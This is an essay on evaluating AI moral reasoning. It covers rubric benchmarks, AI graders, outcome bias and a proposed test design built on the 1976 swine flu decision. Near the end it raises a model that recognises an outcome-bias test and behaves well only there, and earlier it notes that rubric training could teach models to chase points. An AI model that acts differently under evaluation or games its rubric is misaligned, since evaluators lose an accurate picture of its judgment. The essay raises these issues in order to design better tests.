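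Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers also calculated each response's score per 1,000 characters. On traces, this moved Claude Opus 4.1 from tenth place to first and a small Qwen model from first to eighth. Neither ranking is obviously right, because the original score rewards padding and the adjusted one halves the score of an answer that is twice as long, even if every sentence in it is useful.

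In several model families, the largest model did not have the best uncorrected score. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the test partly measures how much a model writes.

### Five abilities, and cases with clutter

Kilov and colleagues divide moral reasoning into five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing their importance, explaining why each one matters, combining the reasons into a judgment, and noticing what further information is needed. Noticing missing information is part of judging a decision ex ante. The third mayor was at fault for not opening the forecast, and a test that collects only verdicts can't show whether a model would have asked to see it.

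In the first experiment, members of the public and six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered questions about 12 published cases. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities, and GPT-4o did better on four.

The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at spotting relevant features, and two did worse at weighing them. On spotting features, the researchers' estimates imply that a rater would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer over one from a member of the public about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

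The drop suggests that tidy cases make the task easier for a model. However, the new cases were also unpublished, so the models could not have been trained on them, and we can't tell which change mattered more. The human answers also came from different people in the two experiments. In both, the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer, which made the comparison harder for the models.

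Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public on any ability. Perhaps their training doesn't help much with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps lay raters don't recognise what it adds. The raters did not agree closely. About ten people rated each comparison, and on average 72 to 73% sided with the majority, when random choices would have produced a little over 60%.

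*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence. All but one asked models for verdicts, and three quarters compared models' judgments with a reference answer. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None checked whether a model's verdict was based on the reasons it gave.

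Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no correct verdict for a model to match. Voting doesn't solve this, because people whose own views are consistent can produce inconsistent majorities. Suppose Ann thinks the flood risk was serious and the evacuation affordable, so she concludes that the second mayor should have evacuated. Ben thinks the risk was serious but the evacuation unaffordable, and Cal thinks the evacuation was affordable but the risk wasn't serious, so both defend the mayor. Majorities then hold that the risk was serious and the evacuation affordable, but also that the mayor was right to stay.

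These tests would instead measure whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable ones. A model that calls staying put a bad decision only when the river floods would fail to treat similar cases alike. This requirement is harder to apply to blame, because Moore and Zimmerman disagree about whether two cases with different outcomes are morally similar.

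### Rubrics that ask for too much

A low score on MoReBench could mean that a model overlooked something important, or that an expert demanded something optional. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the second explains much of the shortfall. (Lazar also worked on both of the more sceptical papers just described.)

Models first did the experts' task of writing a rubric. In 100 scenarios, the rubrics of three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the experts' rubrics contained, although the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68 to 72%. The models could therefore list considerations that they had left out of their answers. But the rubrics of four much smaller models covered 81 to 86%. A long list can apparently match most of an expert's list without showing much judgment about which items matter.

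The model-written rubrics also contained more than twice as many unshared points as the experts' rubrics. Many of these were about how to reason or give advice, such as separating facts from assumptions. The numbers of unshared points about consequences, harm and benefit were almost the same (878 from the models and 917 from the experts).

Zhu and Lazar then checked the experts' criteria against MoReBench's own instructions, under which a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the 11,450 public criteria broke this rule and proposed replacements, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. One criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with "an unclear path forward". Its replacement is about the practical effects of refusing, including on treatment options. With the new criteria, the average score of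 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

In the climbing example, for instance, four criteria together worth 10 points concern Alex's strength and Maya's role as Alex's advocate, which a good answer could easily omit. If those criteria were removed, the same imaginary answer would score 33/41 (80%) instead of 33/51 (65%).

Broader criteria are easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise somewhat. GPT-5.4 was also the strictest of three AI judges that Zhu and Lazar compared on a sample of scenarios, and all three agreed on a violation in only 24% of the experts' criteria. Still, each of the three found that the experts broke the rule more often than the AI models did. This is fairly good evidence that the original scores were too low, but it doesn't show that models reason well. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89%, ahead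 of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84%. The new criteria may therefore be so easy to meet that they don't separate good reasoning from passable reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of rubric can't properly test whether a recommendation fits the reasons for it, and that nobody can say whether 60% is a poor result without human scores on the same task. The closest comparison is the philosophers' essays in the neutrality test, which also scored well below full marks.

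### Principled language from models of every size

A model might mention all the right considerations without being guided by them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. AI graders sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to acting on universal principles.

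The graders put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of human adults. Model size made little difference. The smallest model averaged 5.2, and all 13 averages fell between 5 and 6. Answers in denser, more complex prose tended to receive a higher stage.

Some models gave reasons that appealed to high principles but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. MoReBench uses GPT-oss-120b as its grader, though a model could be inconsistent about its own choices and still be good at checking an answer against a list.

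This mismatch is hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone at any stage could decide for or against stealing the drug, so assigning a stage to the choice itself is questionable. Reasons and choices were also strongly associated across all the models, and Kasat and colleagues did not check their AI graders against human ones. The finding about language is firmer. If a small model sounds about as principled as one many times its size, sounding principled is weak evidence of good judgment.

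Chiu and colleagues have some evidence that reasoning affects choices. When they replaced three models' thinking with an expert's argument for the opposite conclusion, the models changed their choice in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 10% or fewer when the expert's argument supported the same conclusion. This shows that the models respond to arguments someone else supplies, but not that the reasons they write themselves led to their original choices.

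### An AI judge that missed a difference

An experiment outside ethics gives another reason for caution about AI graders. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had Llama 3.3 70B propose 200 ideas for AI research. For half, the model started from an existing paper and could search others published before June 2023, while for the rest it had only a topic name. An AI judge rated the two sets almost identically, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

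Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it closely resembled a paper that many researchers cited or that a leading conference accepted. The ideas based on earlier papers averaged 0.297, about 2.5 times the average of 0.119 for the others. One broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework had received 8 out of 10 from the judge but resembled none of the later papers.

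An AI judge that misses such a difference between research ideas might also miss the difference between good and bad moral reasoning. MoReBench probably reduces this risk by using narrow yes-or-no criteria, whereas Jiang's judge gave broad scores for qualities such as novelty and expected impact.

But later papers are not a neutral standard either, because an idea that nobody pursued scores zero however good it was. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias, and a consensus key has the same weakness. The bias also helps explain why Jiang found that, among the ideas based on earlier papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower. A truly novel idea would resemble fewer papers, so this result doesn't show that the judge was wrong about novelty.

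The difference also varied with how close a resemblance had to be to count, from 1.1-fold under a loose threshold to 3.8-fold under a strict one. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict, so temporal leakage could have raised the scores of both sets.

### Luck in events and the choice of criteria

A model's score for reasoning about the mayors would be the same whether the night was wet or dry, which is an advantage over a consequence key. But the score depends more on whoever writes the rubric. Handoko and colleagues note that most of MoReBench's experts came from Western countries, and experts elsewhere might have chosen other criteria or weights. LaCroix and Luccioni's objection also applies to the weights, since no obvious fact makes respect for Maya's advocacy worth 2 points.

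Hindsight can also bias the rubric. An expert who knows that a town's levee failed will probably make "considers the condition of the levee" a critically important criterion, but might never have thought of it if the levee had held. A model would then lose points for overlooking the danger that happened to come true. Some of MoReBench's scenarios are based on news cases, so this could have happened there, although Chiu and colleagues did not test for it.

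Ignoring the verdict can also be a mistake. MoReBench's scenarios are meant to have more than one defensible answer, but the mayors had only one, because evacuating was clearly better given the forecast. A model could discuss the forecast, the buses, the lost wages and the danger to residents, admit some uncertainty, and still recommend staying. A rubric that favored neither conclusion might give that response nearly full marks, even though staying was the worse decision.

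Handoko and colleagues suggest using the rubrics to train models' reasoning. This might teach models to consider more of what matters, but it would also reward them for mentioning whatever earns points. Raters of intelligence reports complained that their scale gave marks for headings, and a model in training could similarly learn to earn points without making better decisions.

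## How to build a test that does not reward luck

A rubric that ignores the verdict can reward a model for recommending the worse option, while a consequence key can reward it for luck. Grading the verdict without rewarding luck takes several methods. How they fit together is easiest to see in a real decision, such as the US government's 1976 decision to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that did not occur.

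### What officials knew in March 1976

In January 1976, influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one of them died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that people under 50 had no antibodies to it.

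At the request of a later health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) used files and interviews to reconstruct what happened next in *The Swine Flu Affair*. By March, investigators had found 13 sick soldiers and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread between people anywhere else in the world. The CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer.

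The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommending a $134 million vaccination programme. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official said it was unknown. Mathews told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke. He announced the programme that afternoon.

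Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths. A CDC official also blamed the programme for a rise in measles, saying it had taken resources from other work.

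Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that officials could reasonably have started making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but should not have given it to everyone without better evidence. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the government's choice because they think overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to start vaccinating is open to serious question. Under an answer key based on consequences, Sencer would lose the dispute because no pandemic came, and would have won it if one had.

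### Deciding what to grade

"Was the swine flu programme right?" could be about the facts, the evidence, how much blame Ford deserves, or what the government owed people who were paralysed. A test of decision quality needs a narrower question, such as "Given what Ford knew or could readily have found out by 24 March 1976, was it a sound decision to vaccinate everyone that autumn?"

The question has to specify whose decision is being judged, because Ford and Sencer had different information. Sencer had chaired the meeting at which Alexander raised stockpiling. Ford never heard about the idea, and Alexander was not among the scientists invited to the White House. Ford asked for objections and offered to hear doubts in private. His duty to find out may also have required him to insist on a numerical estimate, so the test should state what he could have asked and how long he had.

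It also has to give the date, because officials made several decisions about the same programme. By July, no new cases had appeared for months, and most specialists thought the odds of a pandemic were falling. Ford asked whether anything had changed, and his health officials told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. A model could reasonably approve of the March decision and condemn the July decision to continue.

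### Building the case file

The case file should contain only documents dated before the decision. For Ford's decision, these include the laboratory findings, the committee's minutes, Sencer's memo and a list of uncertainties from the budget office. CDC staff wrote a useful study of stockpiling in May, after Ford's decision, so it belongs only in a file on the July decision.

Later accounts can be wrong even when they come from the people involved. Sencer and Millar recall that the CDC recommended the second of four options, but the recommended option is listed fourth in the memo Sencer wrote in 1976. They also recall that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but its death toll is the second fact in the memo.

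The experts' private odds are harder to handle. Neustadt and Fineberg collected them in interviews after everyone knew no pandemic had come, so hindsight may have lowered them. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) provide a partial check. They polled experts for an economic analysis that was published the day before vaccination began and used an epidemic probability of 10%. The analysis came out too late to include in the file, but it suggests the remembered range is roughly right. A test writer could run the case with and without the private odds to see how much they matter.

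Choosing the documents can also introduce hindsight. Alexander's question stands out in Neustadt and Fineberg's book partly because later events made it look wise, while the sentence they quote from the minutes records only an agreement to produce vaccine and plan for its use. As with the cabinet papers on Munich, the safest approach is to set the selection rule in advance and have someone who doesn't know the case apply it. The writer should also avoid labels that reflect the outcome, such as WNYC Studios' introduction of the story as the "lethal pandemic that wasn't".

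The next step is to check whether the file reveals the outcome. Suppose 40 people who don't recognise the case read it and estimate the chance that a pandemic followed. An average of about 10% would be close to what experts thought at the time. An average of 1% would suggest that the file hints at the outcome, although these readers might just be sceptical. Over 50 cases, the evaluator could check whether readers consistently predict events better than people did at the time, which would be stronger evidence of a leak. The evaluator should run the same check on the model, along with a leakage audit, because its training data may have included the outcome.

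### Asking for more than a verdict

The model should give its options, probabilities, reasons and verdict separately, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another.

Sencer's memo listed four choices: no action, a limited federal role, a programme run entirely by government, and one that also used private doctors. It left out an option that Alexander raised at the time, which was to make the vaccine and hold it until a second outbreak. A model that chooses only from Sencer's list has missed that option. A model should also get credit for asking what new evidence would change the plan.

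The model should estimate separately how likely the virus was to spread and how deadly it would be if it did. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Mathews had merged the two. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that such a pandemic would be as bad as 1918 was also 2%, then the chance of both was 1 in 2,500, which is very far from a prediction of a million deaths.

The evaluator can check these estimates against past frequencies without using the outcome. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review that found ten definite pandemics and ten possible ones in about 250 years. The average interval was 24 years for the definite ones and 12 years for all of them, which gives a chance of roughly 4 to 8% in any one year. If a model's estimate rises from 6% to 60%, Bayes' rule implies that the Fort Dix outbreak was more than 20 times as likely if a pandemic was coming as if one wasn't.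 There may be an argument for that ratio, but the model's answer should include it.

A rubric can score a model's reasons, provided that the people writing it don't know how the case ended. Someone who knows about the paralysis cases might require an answer to mention Guillain-Barré syndrome, which nobody raised with Ford. It would be fairer to check whether the model allows for side effects too rare to show up in trials. At a rate of 1 in 105,000, a trial of 5,000 people would have less than a 5% chance of including a case.

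**Verdict.** The model says whether the decision was sound on a scale from 0 to 100, and which option it would have recommended.

### Letting a panel set the range

People who don't know the ending then decide which verdicts are defensible. Suppose a panel of 12 includes doctors, health officials, ethicists and members of the public, since the public would have received the vaccine. Each panellist reads the file and marks every option that a reasonable official could have chosen. Eleven accept stockpiling, eight accept vaccinating everyone, four accept vaccinating only people at high risk, and one accepts doing nothing. If the test writer decided beforehand that an option needs at least three votes, a model loses marks only for recommending that officials do nothing.

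For the two mayors, the panel might accept only evacuation. A range therefore avoids the main problem with a neutral rubric, which treats every question as open.

Panellists should answer alone before any discussion, because people may hold back their doubts in a group. One of the scientists who met with Ford later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real. Panellists should also give their own probabilities and say how they weigh money against lives, because their overall verdicts may not follow from their estimates, as in the RAND study of neck artery surgery.

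### Swapping the ending

To measure outcome bias directly, the evaluator prepares three versions of the same file that differ only in how they end. In the first, no pandemic comes and the government stops the programme. In the second, a pandemic arrives in November and kills 60,000 people, most of them unvaccinated. The third has no ending. The evaluator shows the model each version in a fresh session and asks it to rate the decision from 0 to 100.

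The favourable ending is the one that makes the decision look better, even if that ending is worse for everyone. It is the pandemic for Ford and the flood for the mayor who evacuates.

The outcome-sensitivity score is the average rating with the favourable ending minus the average rating with the unfavourable one. In this invented example, each figure is the average of 20 runs.

| Decision | Favourable ending | No ending | Unfavourable ending | Shift |
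|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | 78 | 70 | 52 | 26 |
| Evacuate the town | 90 | 88 | 84 | 6 |
| Stay in the town | 35 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Operate on the heart patient | 80 | 76 | 65 | 15 |
| **Average** | **70.75** | **63.5** | **54.75** | **16** |

The score is 16 points. Compared with the version without an ending, bad luck lowers the ratings by 8.75 points on average, and good luck raises them by 7.25. For the mayor who stays, nearly all of the shift comes from good luck raising the ratings.

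Four cases are too few to measure the score precisely. With this much variation between them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 29. With 64 independent cases and the same variation, it would run from about 14 to 18.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. After a good result, a model that overcorrects might rate one decision 10 points lower and another 10 points higher, for an average shift of 0. The evaluator should also report the average size of the shifts, ignoring their direction. Random variation alone will make that figure larger than zero, so the evaluator needs to compare it with the differences between repeated runs of the same version.

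If a grader changes a rating after learning the outcome, the change is a mistake only if the file already contained what the decider knew. If the file omits the experts' odds, the fact that a pandemic happened is some evidence that the experts had reason to expect one, and a sensible grader would raise the rating a little.

### Scoring the recommendation over every plausible ending

A model's recommendation may be bad even if the ending doesn't affect it. To check, the evaluator can work out how well each option would do under every plausible ending and weight the results by probability. The assumptions below are illustrative, and a real test would take its assumptions from the panel.

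- If a pandemic comes, there is a 50% chance that it kills 30,000 people, roughly as in 1968, a 45% chance that it kills 60,000, as in 1957, and a 5% chance that it kills 500,000. The last figure is close to the 546,000 excess US deaths in 1918 cited in *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. The average is 67,000 deaths.
- Half the population gets the vaccine in time, and it prevents 70% of the deaths among them, in the middle of the 60 to 80% effectiveness that experts expected against illness. Vaccinating everyone who is willing would therefore prevent 35% of all deaths, or 23,450 on average.
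- The programme costs $300 million, including people's time and the other health work it displaces. If society would spend $300,000 to prevent one death, this is equivalent to 1,000 deaths. Unknown side effects add 100 deaths, for a total of 1,100.
- Making and storing the vaccine accounts for 400 of the 1,100. Waiting for a second outbreak before using it would prevent 80% as many deaths as vaccinating in advance.

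The table shows the net number of deaths each option would prevent if the chance of a pandemic is 10%, with costs converted into deaths. Doing nothing scores 0 in every row.

| Ending | Probability | Vaccinate everyone | Stockpile and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pandemic | 90% | −1,100 | −400 |
| 30,000 deaths | 5% | 9,400 | 7,300 |
| 60,000 deaths | 4.5% | 19,900 | 15,700 |
| 500,000 deaths | 0.5% | 173,900 | 138,900 |
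| **Weighted average** | | **1,245** | **1,406** |

Stockpiling is slightly better than vaccinating everyone, and both are much better than doing nothing. A consequence key would use only the first row, where doing nothing is best.

If p is the probability of a pandemic, vaccinating everyone is worth 23,450p − 1,100, which is positive when p is above 4.7%. Stockpiling is worth 18,060p − 400. (The 18,060 is 80% of 23,450, minus the 700 it costs to give the vaccine if it is needed.) On these assumptions, doing nothing is best below about 2.2%, stockpiling is best from there to 13%, and vaccinating everyone is best above 13%. The experts' private range of 2 to 20% overlaps all three ranges, so telling Ford that the probability was unknown didn't give him enough information to identify the best option.

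The harm from waiting matters just as much. If a stockpile would save only half as many lives as vaccinating in advance, vaccinating in advance becomes the best option when the chance of a pandemic is above 5.6%. CDC staff later estimated that vaccinating the country would take at least 9 to 11 weeks from the order to start. Some leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have both planned and vaccinated within two months. In 1957 and 1968, influenza peaked 14 or 15 weeks after the virus was first detected, so a few weeks could have made a large difference. Sencer and Alexander could have agreed about the chance of a pandemic and still disagreed about what to do.

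The threshold can also depend on values. Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee, described the decision as a table with four cells, in which avoidable harm occurs only if there is a pandemic and no programme. If unnecessary vaccination counts as no harm, vaccination is justified at any probability of a pandemic above zero. Alexander thought one should be conservative about putting foreign material into people's bodies. Someone who agrees would assign more harm to each unnecessary vaccination and require a higher probability of a pandemic before vaccinating.

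By July the manufacturers had produced much of the vaccine, so the money for it was already spent. Suppose the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 3%. On the same assumptions, keeping the vaccine in storage would prevent about 540 deaths, while using it would prevent only about 4. The July decision was therefore much harder to defend than the March one, regardless of how things turned out.

### Where the real outcome belongs

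Like AIVAT, weighting the endings removes the luck of a single case, but it relies on having the right probabilities. Evaluators can check those probabilities against real outcomes if they pool many cases and use a measure such as the Brier score. They can learn little about whether 10% was a good estimate from the fact that the pandemic didn't happen, but that result becomes useful when they score the forecast as one of a hundred about unrelated events.

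Real outcomes can also improve later estimates of the odds. Stallones told the committee that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. But before 1976, scientists had mostly discovered new strains that were already spreading widely, so strains that died out in one army camp may have gone unnoticed. Fort Dix was evidence that a new strain can fail to spread widely. Anyone estimating the risk in 1977 should have taken that evidence into account, but it doesn't make the March 1976 estimates any worse.

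The same applies to the side effects. The paralysis cases hardly change the calculation for March. At the rates Neustadt and Fineberg report, vaccinating 100 million people would cause about 950 cases, 50 of them fatal. If each of the other 900 counts as a tenth of a death, the total is 140 instead of the assumed 100, and the probability at which vaccinating beats doing nothing rises only from 4.7% to 4.9%. Sencer and Millar similarly write that the benefits would have far outweighed this risk if the virus had been spreading. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* notes that weighing the benefits and risks looks simple in hindsight, since the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix.

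Outcomes can also test the panel's criteria. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend separating decisions that have different deadlines, because officials had only two weeks to order the vaccine but months to decide whether to use it. If that advice is good, decisions that follow it should turn out better on average, though detecting the difference would take a long series of decisions. A criterion that made no difference over several hundred decisions would need another justification, such as respect for the people affected.

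### Which steps researchers have tested

The design as a whole is a proposal, although researchers have tried versions of several parts, mostly outside AI ethics.

| Step | Existing evidence | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Case file that stops at the decision | Zhu and colleagues found that later summaries made diagnosis easier for models. | Checking whether readers can guess the ending of a moral case |
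| Separate scores | Hospitals score phases of care separately, and MoReBench scores reasons. | Scoring options, probabilities, reasons and verdict on one historical case |
| Panel that doesn't know the ending | Plaum and colleagues compared doctors' ratings with and without endings. | Using such a panel to set a range of verdicts for a model |
| Outcome-swapped pairs | Psychologists have used them on people for decades, and Almeida and colleagues used them on four models from 2023. | A standard sensitivity score for the moral verdicts of current models |
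| Weighting all endings | Helzner measured how closely models' choices follow expected utility. | Grading moral recommendations this way, with stakes set by a panel |
| Outcomes pooled over many cases | Metaculus and Canadian intelligence analysts score forecasts this way. | Checking whether a moral panel's criteria predict good results |

### Recognisable cases and models that notice the test

The swine flu programme is probably in the model's training data, so the model's verdict on the file without an ending may still depend on how things turned out. Changing the names won't help much, because a president's plan to vaccinate a whole country after one soldier died is easy to recognise. Removing the comparison with 1918 would disguise the case better, but that comparison was one of the main reasons for the decision. A version with an invented pandemic would also contradict the training data,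 and the model might treat it as fiction. Ford's decision is therefore better as a worked example than as a test item. Local decisions that few people wrote about would be safer test items, as would decisions made after the model's training ended.

Panellists will disagree, and the test gets easier to pass as the range of options they accept widens. If they accept every option, the evaluator can't use the case to tell good recommendations from bad ones, but can still use it to measure outcome sensitivity. Seeing more evidence may narrow panellists' disagreement about probabilities, but may not narrow their disagreement about Alexander's principle. Panellists can also share a mistake. Many flu experts in 1976 believed, from very few examples, that pandemics came about once a decade, and a panel of those experts would probably have accepted that belief even without knowing the outcome.

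A model might also recognize a test of outcome bias. Separate sessions stop it from comparing two versions, but a question about whether a decision was sound "regardless of the result" reveals the purpose. The model might then ignore the ending in the test but rely on it when a user asks for a review of an employee's work. The evaluator could put some pairs into ordinary tasks, such as writing a performance review, and compare how much the ending shifts the model's judgments there and in the direct questions. A much larger shift in the ordinary tasks would suggest that the direct questions underestimate the bias.

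Some questions should have answers that depend on the outcome, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every outcome. For example, the test could ask what the government owed people who became ill after vaccination. Congress had let them claim against the federal government, which by February 1977 faced 104 claims worth almost $11 million. A model that gives the same answer whether or not anyone was harmed doesn't understand when outcomes matter.

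A model can also get a low sensitivity score by being consistently wrong. One that rates every decision at 70 scores a perfect 0, even though it rates the mayor who stays as highly as the one who evacuates. The evaluator should therefore report the share of verdicts within the panel's range next to the sensitivity score, and not average the two. A model with a sensitivity of 6 and 85% of its verdicts within the range is a better judge, despite its bias, than one with a sensitivity of 0 and only 40% within the range.

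Changing the odds instead of the ending would expose the first model's problem more directly. Under the assumptions above, the best option would be to do nothing if the stated chance of a pandemic were 1%, and to vaccinate everyone if it were 30%. A model that always prefers precaution would recommend vaccination both times, and its sensitivity score would not reveal the error.
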